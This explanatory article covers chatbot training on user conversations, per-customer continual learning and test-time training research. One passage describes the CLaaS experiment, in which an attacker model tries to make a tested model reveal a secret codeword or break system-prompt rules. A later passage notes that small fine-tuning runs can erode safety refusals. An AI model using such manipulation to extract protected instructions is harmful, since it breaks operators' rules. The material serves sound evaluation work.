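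In 2026 Anthropic began keeping user data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The change also affected business customers, several of which had agreements that Anthropic would retain nothing. Anthropic said it was keeping the data for safety work, so the longer storage is not evidence of training.

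### What Stanford researchers found in 28 documents

King and colleagues compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025, and took account of Anthropic's later change. By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened new accounts to find the notices users would see. They labelled passages by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work. They avoided language models for this because of the risk of errors.

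All six companies in the study appear to train on users' chats by default. Important details often appeared only in help pages or product notices, not in the main policy. The researchers had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google did so for teenagers who had opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did so because these companies accepted users from the age of 13 and described no separate treatment for minors. That inference is reasonable, but it's weaker evidence than a company's statement.

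The evidence about Amazon is also thin. Its privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may review and retain users' interactions to improve its services, including AI models. Amazon's default is "Not Specified" in the study's comparison table, although the abstract includes it among the six. The study is also inconsistent about Google, which is grouped with Meta in the text as having no clear way to opt out but is listed in the table as having one.

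The study's main weakness is that King and colleagues sometimes treat a policy that permits training as evidence that the company does it. They acknowledge that companies use words like "may", but argue that "unless explicitly disclaimed, these companies are training on chat conversations". They are probably right in general, since chats are valuable and several companies openly describe training on them. But a company also has reason to reserve rights it hasn't used yet.

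### From permission to changed weights

Before a chat can change a released model, the company has to store it, keep it after any filtering, select it for a training run and then release the resulting weights. Most chats may not pass all these steps. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, hearts were so rare that the 100,000 in the training data probably came from at least 100 million answers. Meta therefore used at most about 1 percent of the available answers.

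A company may also use chats to train a model other than the chatbot. Anthropic's plan to improve its detection of harmful content could mean updating a separate classifier without changing Claude's weights. At Google, human reviewers look at some chats and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models' answers. A Gemini user's question could therefore affect the weights through a reviewer's answer, even if Google never trains the model to reproduce the original conversation.

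Users also can't rely on privacy policies to learn how much data a product collects. In a July 2026 test, Grok Build, a coding tool from Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Axios reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, had promised to delete all user data uploaded up to then. Deleting the data would not undo any training already done on it, and the promise does not establish whether any such training took place.

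### How soon a chat could reach a released model

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no information about the world. If a company collected no training data after the cutoff, the shortest possible delay between a chat and the release of a model trained on it is the time from the cutoff to the release.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives August 2025 as the latest date of data collection and 11 December 2025 as the day OpenAI put the model on the EU market. If the training data included users' ChatGPT conversations and collection ended on 31 August, at least 102 days passed between a conversation and the release of the model that had learned from it. If collection ended on 1 August, the minimum was 132 days.

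The true delay could be longer. OpenAI doesn't date the user data separately, and its web crawling for the model also ran until August, so the newest chats in the data may have been months older. The delay could also be shorter, because OpenAI writes that the datasets cover different periods, "with some data collected no later than August 2025", which doesn't strictly exclude later data.

A knowledge cutoff alone would be an even less reliable guide. It usually applies to the text a model learned facts from, and a company can keep post-training the model on newer ratings without teaching it any recent news. For Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for example, Anthropic gave a date of March 2025 for public web data but no date for user data.

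The delay also depends on the product. OpenAI released major updates to GPT-4o about every two months, and Cursor's coding model could learn from a session within about five hours. Anthropic's retention period would allow it to train a model in 2030 on a chat from late 2025. Permission to use chats "to improve our models" could cover any of these schedules.

### What would be stronger evidence

A statement about a named model is better evidence than a general policy. Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the technical report published with the models, that the training data included chats from users who had opted in, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. OpenAI was less clear in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. It listed information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" as training data, according to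 Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, so a reader can't tell how much came from users.

In its summary for GPT-5.2, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had trained the model on users' interactions with the model itself, and "Yes" for interactions with its other products and services, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The answers probably differ because people were talking to earlier models in ChatGPT when OpenAI collected the data. The summary follows an EU template that requires this disclosure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It doesn't include the number of chats or their share of the training data, and the accompanying explanation again uses the phrase "may use". The latest version is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release.

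GitHub also reports results from such training. Before it began training on customers' data, it trained models on interaction data from Microsoft employees and found that users accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. So interaction data had already changed some models' weights and probably improved the models, though GitHub gives no figures.

Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on what they disclose, gave xAI no credit for disclosing which user data had gone into Grok 3, because its *xAI Transparency Report* found only general privacy-policy wording about developing and improving the service. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average developer scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and companies were especially secretive about training data. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly added companies.

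Outsiders could also test whether a model was trained on users' conversations by planting text. For example, a user could invent a lighthouse, give it a random six-digit door code and mention both in ChatGPT conversations. When a new model came out, a friend with a separate account could turn off web search and ask for the code. A random guess would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that the model had been trained on the planted text.

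Using another account rules out Ines's saved memories, but she would also have to keep the code off the web. King and colleagues note that OpenAI once let search engines index chats that users had shared, so a crawler could have collected the text from a public page. If Ines planted a different code each week, the newest one the model could reproduce would help date the training data. If GPT-5.2 reproduced a code from late September, that would mean OpenAI had collected some of the model's training data after August.

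If the model didn't know the code, that would prove little. OpenAI filters personal information out of its training data, and a model may not memorise a sentence it encounters only once. Ines could repeat the code in many chats, but a filter that removes duplicates might discard most of the copies. OpenAI could even use her ratings to train ChatGPT to give shorter or friendlier answers without teaching it anything about the lighthouse.

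## Models whose weights are adapted to one user or company

Some products train a model on one customer's data and give the resulting model to that customer alone. A chatbot trained on its users' chats, by contrast, is the same for everyone. Companies that train a model for each customer call this memory or personal AI, but other companies use the same terms for products that only store notes.

### Notes, one-off training and continued training

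Suppose a law firm requires a particular partner to read every contract before the client does. An AI assistant could learn this rule in three ways.

The simplest way to adapt an AI system to one user or company is to store a note that the software adds to the prompt. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* gives two examples: ChatGPT's memory, and the "auto memory" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which takes notes on users' preferences. When the information changes, for example because an employee retires, someone edits the note.

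The second way is to train a private version of a model once, on the firm's own documents. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in August 2023, and Google and Amazon have offered similar services on their cloud platforms. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a version on them. That version stays the same until the customer orders another, so it may keep sending contracts to Okafor after the retirement.

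The third way is to keep training the model. In a talk hosted by AI Engineer, the speaker describes schedules that range from training once on a batch of usage records, to training on a batch each day, to training while the system serves users. The speaker calls the last the "holy grail" of continual learning.

Marketing often leaves it unclear whether a customer's model is trained once or continually. Personal AI, for example, promotes small "personalized" language models that users own and control, which could mean either.

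### What Engram, Noeri and First Person Labs offer

Engram has said the most about changing weights for each customer. It launched on 23 June 2026 with $98 million from investors including General Catalyst, Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia Capital. Engram (2026) promises each customer a "compact, continuously improving memory", but the company didn't say in its launch announcement how often the weights change.

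Engram co-founder Jessy Lin explains in *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast from Engram investor Sequoia Capital, that the company trains a model for each team, largely with adapters. The training material includes the team's documents and its members' conversations with AI agents. Engram needs access to a model's weights to do this, so open models are the easiest starting point.

AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* lists Engram's first product as an agent service for large shared workspaces. Engram's work on Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in August 2026. In its work with Harvey, which makes AI for law firms, Engram combines trained weights with structured notes and document search rather than relying on weights alone.

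Training directly on a firm's documents works badly. In *Scaling Compute on Context*, Engram co-founder Jack Morris (2026) explains that a model can learn to predict a set of financial reports almost perfectly and still produce nonsense when asked to write. It also can't answer a question unless the documents contain both the question and its answer. In a better method, called self-study, the model writes questions and answers about the documents and is then trained to answer as if the documents were in the prompt.

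Self-study has a limit too, because the model eventually learns all the material it generated. Morris reports that Engram's early training runs reached a plateau, and the steadily rising curve in his talk was a goal rather than a result. He says the company is now looking for ways to make the exercises harder as the model improves.

Engram says its models match or beat the best general models while using up to 100 times fewer tokens. Simon Last, co-founder of Notion, which is testing the models in its workspace software, says they are approaching that quality with about ten times fewer tokens. Neither figure includes the computing used for training beforehand. Lin also said that "everybody's waiting" for the first convincing demonstration of an AI intern that improves as people teach it.

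In *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri says its customers' AIs will train their own models and revise their own tools and skills, so both the weights and the software around them would change. The company announced $110 million in funding in November 2026. On its site, it invites companies to get in touch but describes no product that anyone can sign up for.

| Company | What customers can use | What it promises | What changes |
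|---|---|---|---|
| Engram | An agent service, plus tests with partners | Eventually, a different model for everyone | Adapter weights, alongside notes and search |
| Noeri | Projects arranged with the company | AI that improves itself on real work | Weights, skills and tools |
| First Person Labs | Unclear | More personal AI than today's products | Unclear |

First Person Labs is the hardest company to classify. Hornstein describes it as a start-up that thinks models can become more personal than ChatGPT or Claude Code are with their current memory features. Either better notes or new weights could achieve that.

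### How CLaaS trains a model while it works

None of these three companies has described its training loop in full, but a research prototype shows how such a service could work. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) connects an agent to a model through an ordinary chat interface and trains the model in the background on the conversations.

One test measured resistance to manipulation. The system prompt sets rules, such as never revealing a codeword and always using formal English. Another model plays a user who tries to make the tested model break a rule, and it learns from each failed attempt. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, kept to its rules in 54.3 percent of scenarios when the attacker had one attempt and 27.2 percent when it had three.

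The training loop has four steps:

1. The model answers, and an automatic checker scores the answer 1 if it follows every rule and 0 otherwise.
2. The server stores the exchange and its score in a buffer that holds up to 512 examples.
3. Once the buffer holds at least 32 examples, the trainer picks 32 at random and uses them to adjust a LoRA adapter.
4. The server loads the new adapter and carries on. The trainer can reuse an example for a set number of updates before discarding it.

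Cursor collects billions of tokens per update and can afford to use only fresh data. CLaaS had 100 scenarios in total, so it had to reuse examples, even though they were no longer on-policy. To correct for this, it compares the current model with the version that wrote the answer:

ρ = probability now / probability then

Suppose the model gave a word in a successful answer a 20 percent probability when it wrote the answer, and now gives that word 30 percent. Then ρ is 30/20, or 1.5. Two of the three training methods in the experiment cap ρ at 1.2, so this example would no longer raise the word's probability. The cap keeps a few old successes from dominating training.

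REINFORCE++ and PPO learn only from the scores, while the third method, SDPO, also uses written feedback. A slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher, gets a message stating whether the answer passed. After a failure, the message adds that the user was attacking and that system instructions take priority. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the model answers without the message. Cursor used a similar technique when it inserted hints into Composer 2.5's training sessions.

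| Method | Rules kept in scenarios not yet trained on | Rules kept in all scenarios at the end | Average loss on earlier scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Past feedback added to the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

SDPO's score of 61.2 percent is a better guide to how it would handle new attacks than its score of 75.2 percent, because the higher score includes scenarios it had trained on. Reusing examples raised SDPO's final score from 45.3 percent when each example lasted for one update to 75.2 percent when each lasted for 50, but REINFORCE++ collapsed when examples lasted for 50 updates.

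The comparison with prompting is less impressive than it looks, because Fallah and colleagues filled the prompt with up to 20,000 tokens of raw feedback, dropping the oldest first, without condensing it into general lessons. The model performed slightly worse with this prompt than with no learning. Well-edited notes might have done better.

The experiment also measured only resistance to attacks. The message after every failure described the user as an attacker, so the model might have learned to distrust honest users too, which these scores wouldn't show.

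Each update took 5 to 10 seconds on one specialised chip, while a second chip served the model. A customer's adapter could therefore change several times a minute, too often for anyone to test each version.

The start-up Experiential Labs sells a related service. It builds a simulation from a customer's traffic and trains a model in it, and the customer owns the weights. The CLaaS paper argues for learning from live use partly because realistic simulations of complex environments cost too much. Experiential Labs appears to expect that real traffic will make them cheaper to build.

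### When learning belongs in the weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests notes more fairly. It compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the system prompt, and ACE, which edits a playbook of lessons, leave the weights unchanged. Four others train the whole model, and the remaining two compress information into a small set of extra or temporary weights.

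| What changed over time | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT, which trains a model while holding it close to its previous version | GEPA improved by almost 40 percent on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Individual facts in Wikipedia | GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, learned some changes without damaging other knowledge | GEPA learned the most changes but got worse on unchanged facts |
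| Trends in company filings from 2015 to 2020 | SDFT predicted later years best | GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse on later years |
| A Gmail account altered by the agent's own actions | Both ACE and training on successful examples | Success fell to nearly zero on ten-step tasks |

No method did best on every task. GEPA's score depended only on the changed facts, so it wasn't penalized for making the others less accurate. SDFT kept the model close to its previous version, which helped preserve old skills but didn't protect facts, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did poorly on the filings because its reward was based on whether a share price rose in the following 30 days, which is mostly noise.

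For Ines's firm, Okafor's retirement is a single changed fact, so a note seems the better place for it. The firm's drafting style is closer to a slow trend spread over thousands of documents, so training may capture it better than a written list of rules would.

The results could differ for larger models, which may make better use of notes, or for models that reason before they answer. Even the Gmail result doesn't show whether notes or training works better, because the two were tested on different models. ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 percent, while training on examples from a stronger model raised an 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40 percent. The paper uses SDPO to mean training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so its SDPO results don't test the version in CLaaS.

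### The case for never stopping, and the case for notes

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks separating training from use was a mistake from the start. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience.

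Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, which says that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent can only hold an approximation of it. The approximation that works best now will later fail in some situations, so the agent must keep revising it. A simulator is also much simpler than the world, and they consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

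The obvious objection is catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton calls "totally curable". He points to the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network so that they can learn again. But the algorithm mainly addresses a related problem, a network's gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, but it has not done so yet.

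The big world hypothesis gives a good reason to keep updating a system, but the updates don't necessarily have to change its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with frozen weights that learn from feedback by storing notes. The notes remained useful when the researchers moved them between models, in both directions. An adapter is harder to move because it adjusts the weights of one particular model. A customer who switches to a better model may have to train a new adapter.

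Researchers increasingly treat notes as a form of learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys a shift from updating weights towards updating memory, skill libraries and other parts outside the model. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in agents as updating the weights, the stored state around them, or both.

Engram's founders reply first that filling the prompt with everything a firm knows is expensive, because a model's working memory for a 70,000-word contract can exceed 100 gigabytes. Their second reply concerns searching, and I find it harder to answer with notes alone.

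A search can only find what someone knows to look for. If Ines asks about a new client, a search of the notes may miss a colleague's dispute with the same client's lawyers because her question didn't mention the dispute. Lin argues that only a model with the firm's history in its weights would make that connection unprompted. *Why We Need Continual Learning*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, compares today's models to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on tattoos and photographs.

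Engram chief executive Dan Biderman calls the question of how to divide information between a model's weights and search "an unsolved problem". As an analogy, he says he would write down last year's hotel room number but memorise the password to his home.

### Private weights and safety training

A small training run can weaken a model's refusals, even when the examples are harmless. Goemans and colleagues warn that new learning could overwrite safety training, which applies to private versions too. Morris acknowledges that further training on synthetic documents overwrites some of what a model learned earlier, and the developer may then have to repeat post-training. In the CLaaS experiments, too high a learning rate made the model collapse within 20 to 40 scenarios.

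Later training can also make a model more obedient to its operator. In CLaaS, it made the model follow rules in a system prompt more closely, but Fallah and colleagues didn't test whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

A safety report on the original model doesn't cover customers' private versions, which outsiders usually can't examine. A customer may be able to examine its own version. Experiential Labs says its customers can run their weights wherever they want, so they could save each version and repeat the safety tests on it. Engram says customers own their memories, but that doesn't necessarily mean they receive a file.

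One person's data is also harder to remove when a team shares an adapter. If an employee leaves the firm and wants her messages removed, deleting the adapter would erase what it had learned from her colleagues as well. The firm would have to train a new adapter without her data.

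## Test-time training, from research papers to products

In most forms of test-time training, the weight changes last only as long as the task, unlike a customer's adapter, which is meant to last. The model adjusts some of its weights while it reads a document, answers using the adjusted weights, and returns to the original weights before the next document. Researchers have made this work in language models with billions of weights, but there is much less evidence that any consumer chatbot does it.

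### A training step for every token

Most language models handle long documents with attention. For every token it reads, the model stores a key (a list of numbers used as a label) and a value (the information stored under that label), and it consults all of them before producing the next token. Recall is nearly perfect, but the computation for each new token grows with the length of the document.

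Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced this growing store with a small network of fixed size that trains on the document as the model reads it. For each token, the small network tries to produce the value v from the key k. With a single table of weights W, its error, or loss, is

ℓ(W) = ‖Wk − v‖²

and one step of training changes the weights to

W − η∇ℓ = W − 2η(Wk − v)kᵀ

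where η is the learning rate. This is self-supervised learning, because the targets come from the text itself and nobody has to label anything.

Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one, so W has only two weights. They start at zero, and η is 0.25. The first token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 1. The network outputs 0, so the error is −1 and the new weights are

(0, 0) − 2 × 0.25 × (−1) × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4)

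Given the same key, the network now outputs 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is halfway to the target. The next token has the key (1, 0) and the value −1.

| | Weights | Output for the first key (target 1) | Output for the second key (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After the first token | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After the second token | (−0.35, 0.40) | 0.11 | −0.35 |

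Storing the second value nearly erased the first because the two keys overlap. A real layer has far more weights and can store more, but a memory of fixed size must eventually lose something.

Training before release sets the starting value of W and the tables that turn tokens into keys and values, so the model learns what is worth storing. After release, the tables stay fixed, and W returns to its starting value for each new text.

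Taking the steps one by one is slow because each depends on the one before. Sun and colleagues therefore processed 16 tokens at a time, calculating all 16 gradients from the weights at the start of the block. They tested models with up to 1.3 billion weights. The models' predictions kept improving through 32,000 tokens of context, while Mamba, a rival design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000.

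### A new adapter for every puzzle

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used the same term for a slower process. They worked on ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

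If a puzzle has four example pairs, the system hides one and trains the model to produce it from the other three. It repeats this with different pairs hidden, then rotates, flips and recolours the grids to create up to 250 training examples. The system trains a new LoRA adapter on these examples for each puzzle before the model attempts the real question.

On 80 puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a model with a billion weights from 5 to 29 percent. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53 percent on the full public validation set, and 61.9 percent, about the average human score, when combined with a system that writes programs. One adapter shared across all the puzzles did worse than separate ones, although sharing helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a different set of tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's ARC competition, describes test-time training as a dominant approach among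 entries based on language models.

### Titans and memory at several speeds

Google researchers took up the idea of a small network that trains while the model reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combined attention over recent text with a memory network for older text. In the notation used above, the memory's update is

Wₜ = (1 − α)Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Sₜ = βSₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ

The gradient ∇ℓ measures surprise, since a token the memory already predicts well barely changes the weights. The β term carries some of that surprise to the following tokens. If a contract names a new party, the next sentence is probably worth remembering even if its wording is ordinary. The α term makes the memory fade. At α = 0.1, less than half of an old entry would remain after seven tokens, so the model sets α separately for each token and can keep it near zero when nothing needs to be forgotten.

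Behrouz and colleagues report that their Titans models, which had 170 to 760 million weights, could handle more than 2 million tokens and beat the comparison models at finding a fact hidden in a long text. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, confirmed that the memory helps when a model has to read a text in pieces. But when the rest of the network was frozen, updating the memory alone did not produce meaningful learning at test time. A company therefore probably can't add such a memory to a finished chatbot without further training.

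*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from one memory to several that change at different speeds. In a standard model, attention responds to every token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training, never change after release. The paper's model, Hope, adds layers that update at rates between these two extremes. The faster layers adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slower ones keep information longer and can help restore some of what the faster ones lose. Behrouz and colleagues call the results promising, including in tests of learning a new language, but describe the models as proofs of concept.

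### Keeping the changes

Discarding the new weights after each session prevents a misleading document from affecting the next user and keeps one client's contract out of another client's answers. But the model has to process the same contract again if a later session needs it.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) studied weight updates meant to last. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a passage and asks it to write notes listing the passage's implications. SEAL trains a LoRA adapter on the notes, and the updated model then answers questions without seeing the passage. The model is then trained on the notes that led to the best answers, so that it learns to write better ones.

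The researchers tested a model with 7 billion weights on passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The table gives the model's percentage of correct answers when it trained on one passage at a time and when it trained on 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's first notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
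| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, which fits Engram's experience with financial reports. After SEAL's training, the small model's notes were at least as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. SEAL can also learn to choose its own training settings. It was tested on eight ARC puzzles, selected because a small model could solve them with the right settings, and 72.5 percent of its attempts succeeded, up from 20 percent before it learned to choose.

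When Zweiger and colleagues applied one update after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. The method is also slow, because the system has to train and evaluate a model to test each set of notes, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages with five sets of notes each would take two to three hours if run one test at a time.

### Training on the document itself

A model can also train on a document by predicting each next token, as in pretraining. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) used the loss from those predictions directly instead of matching keys to values. Its model, TTT-E2E, averages the gradients over each block of about 1,000 tokens and makes one weight update per block. A document of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, produces 128 updates.

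Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the changing weights have to store any information from earlier tokens. These weights are in the feed-forward layers of the last quarter of the network. In a version with 760 million weights, about 88 million change. Each affected part of the network also has a second feed-forward layer that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

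Tandon and colleagues trained the starting weights to predict well after the updates, whereas ordinary pretraining optimizes weights to predict well as they are. During training, they ran each document through the same block-by-block process and adjusted the starting weights to reduce the resulting loss. In a small demonstration, updating conventionally trained weights helped only slightly, while updating weights prepared in this way nearly matched full attention.

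With 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest prompts 2.7 times as fast. But it already predicted better in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so some of its advantage doesn't come from learning at test time. The researchers think this is because the starting weights can specialise in the text immediately ahead, since later updates will prepare the model for the rest.

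TTT-E2E was also poor at recalling exact details. The next table gives the success rate at finding an item hidden in a long text.

| Hidden item | Full attention, 128,000 tokens | TTT-E2E, 8,000 tokens | TTT-E2E, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key | 99% | 100% | 6% |
| Number | 86% | 99% | 5% |
| Long random identifier | 64% | 77% | 3% |

A text of up to 8,000 tokens fits entirely within the attention window. With longer texts, the weights retain the gist but lose details that look irrelevant, such as a six-digit code. A lawyer who needs the exact wording of clause 14 would do better with full attention or a document search.

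TTT-E2E also trains on the model's own answer once it fills a block, so a long answer can change the weights that generate the rest of it. The generated text looked reasonable in a limited check. But Tandon and colleagues used base models with no safety training, so their experiments can't show whether a long document or conversation could weaken a chatbot's refusals.

On 8,000-token texts, training TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long as training with full attention. Developers do most of their pretraining on short texts like these. The researchers suggested starting from an existing model to reduce the training time, but left that for later work.

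### Faster memories in 2026

Several papers from 2026 try to make temporary weights easier to add or more useful. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) uses existing weights in a standard model's feed-forward layers as the temporary weights. *Select-TTT* (2026) credits this approach with making test-time training practical for large language models, but points out that it stores every part of a document with equal strength. If a user asks about the rent, pages about parking dilute the relevant ones. *Select-TTT* takes larger training steps on passages that the model itself links to the words of the question. The model might then have to read the document again to answer a later question on another subject.

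*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds a small set of changeable weights during extra pretraining. When a user sends a prompt, the model uses a direct formula to write the prompt into those weights before it begins to answer. Other work focuses on teaching models what to store. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) asks the model questions about earlier text during post-training, to train its permanent weights to build a more useful temporary memory. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) reports average gains of 25 and 8 percent over conventional supervised training on long-document tasks.

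Researchers often call the temporary weights "fast weights" and the permanent ones "slow weights". *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead uses "fast weights" for prompts. Its method alternates between rewriting a set of prompts with GEPA and updating the model's weights by reinforcement learning while the model uses those prompts. Lessons that apply to only one task can go into the prompts, so less has to be stored in the weights.

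The combination matched the best accuracy of reinforcement learning alone in a third as many steps on two tasks, and about 1.4 times as fast on mathematics. It also left the model better able to learn a new task. A model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone fell to almost zero accuracy when given a fact-checking task and stayed there, while a model trained with the combined method learned the task about as well as one with no earlier training.

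Those results matter for companies that retrain models repeatedly, and they support using notes and weight updates together. But they aren't evidence about test-time training, because the weights change during a training run rather than while a user waits for an answer.

### How AlphaProof practises for one problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a working system that changes its weights to solve a particular problem. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it handles problems that it can't solve by searching:

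1. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions.
2. AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion weights, attempts to prove or disprove them.
3. Lean checks the attempts, and reinforcement learning updates the network's weights.
4. The updated network tries the original problem again.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the competition's hardest problem. Combined with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver-medal score after several days of computing.

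This kind of practice takes a lot of computing. In later tests, many of the newly solved problems took up to 50 days on one of Google's TPU chips, averaged over the problems in the test, which is 100 times the computing in a 12-hour search. That much computing can make sense for a hard theorem, but hardly for a question about a lease.

AlphaProof also avoids two difficulties that chatbots face. Lean provides a reliable reward that flattery can't increase, and mathematicians don't need to know which weights produced a proof because they can check the proof itself.

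### Why longer thinking is something else

Reasoning models also do extra work before they answer, called "test-time compute", which is easily confused with test-time training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens long, and reads them back as it continues. The added text changes what the model is likely to write next, but not its weights. Akyürek and colleagues likewise classify chain-of-thought reasoning, voting among several answers, and search as added computation, and test-time training as a change to the parameters.

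One way to distinguish longer reasoning from test-time training is to delete the text. A reasoning model that has spent an hour on a problem has to start over if its notes are removed, whereas a model trained on a passage with SEAL can still answer some of the questions about it without the passage.

AlphaProof has used both longer search and test-time training. With its weights fixed, extending its search from two minutes to 12 hours on one chip raised its success rate by more than 10 percentage points on past Olympiad problems and on a set of university competition problems. Training on variants of the problems then added another 15 points on each set. A product could combine the two methods by training on its own reasoning as it works, but a "thinking" label or a long wait is not evidence that it does.

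### What is known about products

Whether released models already use test-time training depends partly on the definition. When the small network in a test-time training layer is a single table of weights, as in the worked example, it updates the same way as DeltaNet, an older design. Tandon and colleagues cite Kimi Linear, a language model from Moonshot, as a large-scale test of a DeltaNet variant with a forgetting mechanism. If such designs count as test-time training, a released model may already take something like a training step for every token.

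That definition is too broad to help much in determining whether a product's weights change. Sun and colleagues showed that even ordinary attention fits their framework, as a learner that stores every example. Akyürek and colleagues distinguish this use of "test-time training" from their own, in which the model's existing parameters change.

Engram and Noeri sell AI that keeps learning, but neither claims in its marketing that a model trains on a document while reading it.

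Judging by their makers' explanations, the best-known chatbots use mechanisms other than test-time training. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory as stored text, and Anthropic promises not to update the weights behind a model ID. In December 2025 *Nested Learning* described language models as "largely static" after deployment, and Tandon and colleagues wrote much the same about most AI systems. Both remarks are general and a year old, so they don't rule out a service that changes some weights temporarily. Anthropic's promise might also allow such a service, since every conversation could still begin from the same weights.

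Providers have reasons not to use test-time training, including its poor recall of exact details and the difficulty of serving separate weights for every conversation. But a user couldn't tell by chatting whether a product uses it. A model could give the same answers about a contract whether it held the contract in temporary weights or in attention, and either way it would lose the contract when the conversation ended. Forgetting a code buried in a long document wouldn't prove that a model updates its weights either, because in Tandon and colleagues' test, a model with a short attention window and no weight updates did just as badly.

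## What it costs to keep updating a large model while it serves users

A company can keep a large model learning by updating one shared model, training an adapter for each user, or giving each user a full copy of the weights. Full copies are by far the most expensive, because serving is cheap only when many people use the same weights. Besides hardware, the company has to pay for repeated testing, because each update can damage something the model could already do.

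### One model, a million adapters or a million copies

Most of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the feed-forward layers into many blocks called experts and picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion weights and 384 experts but uses only 32 billion weights per token, according to LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025).

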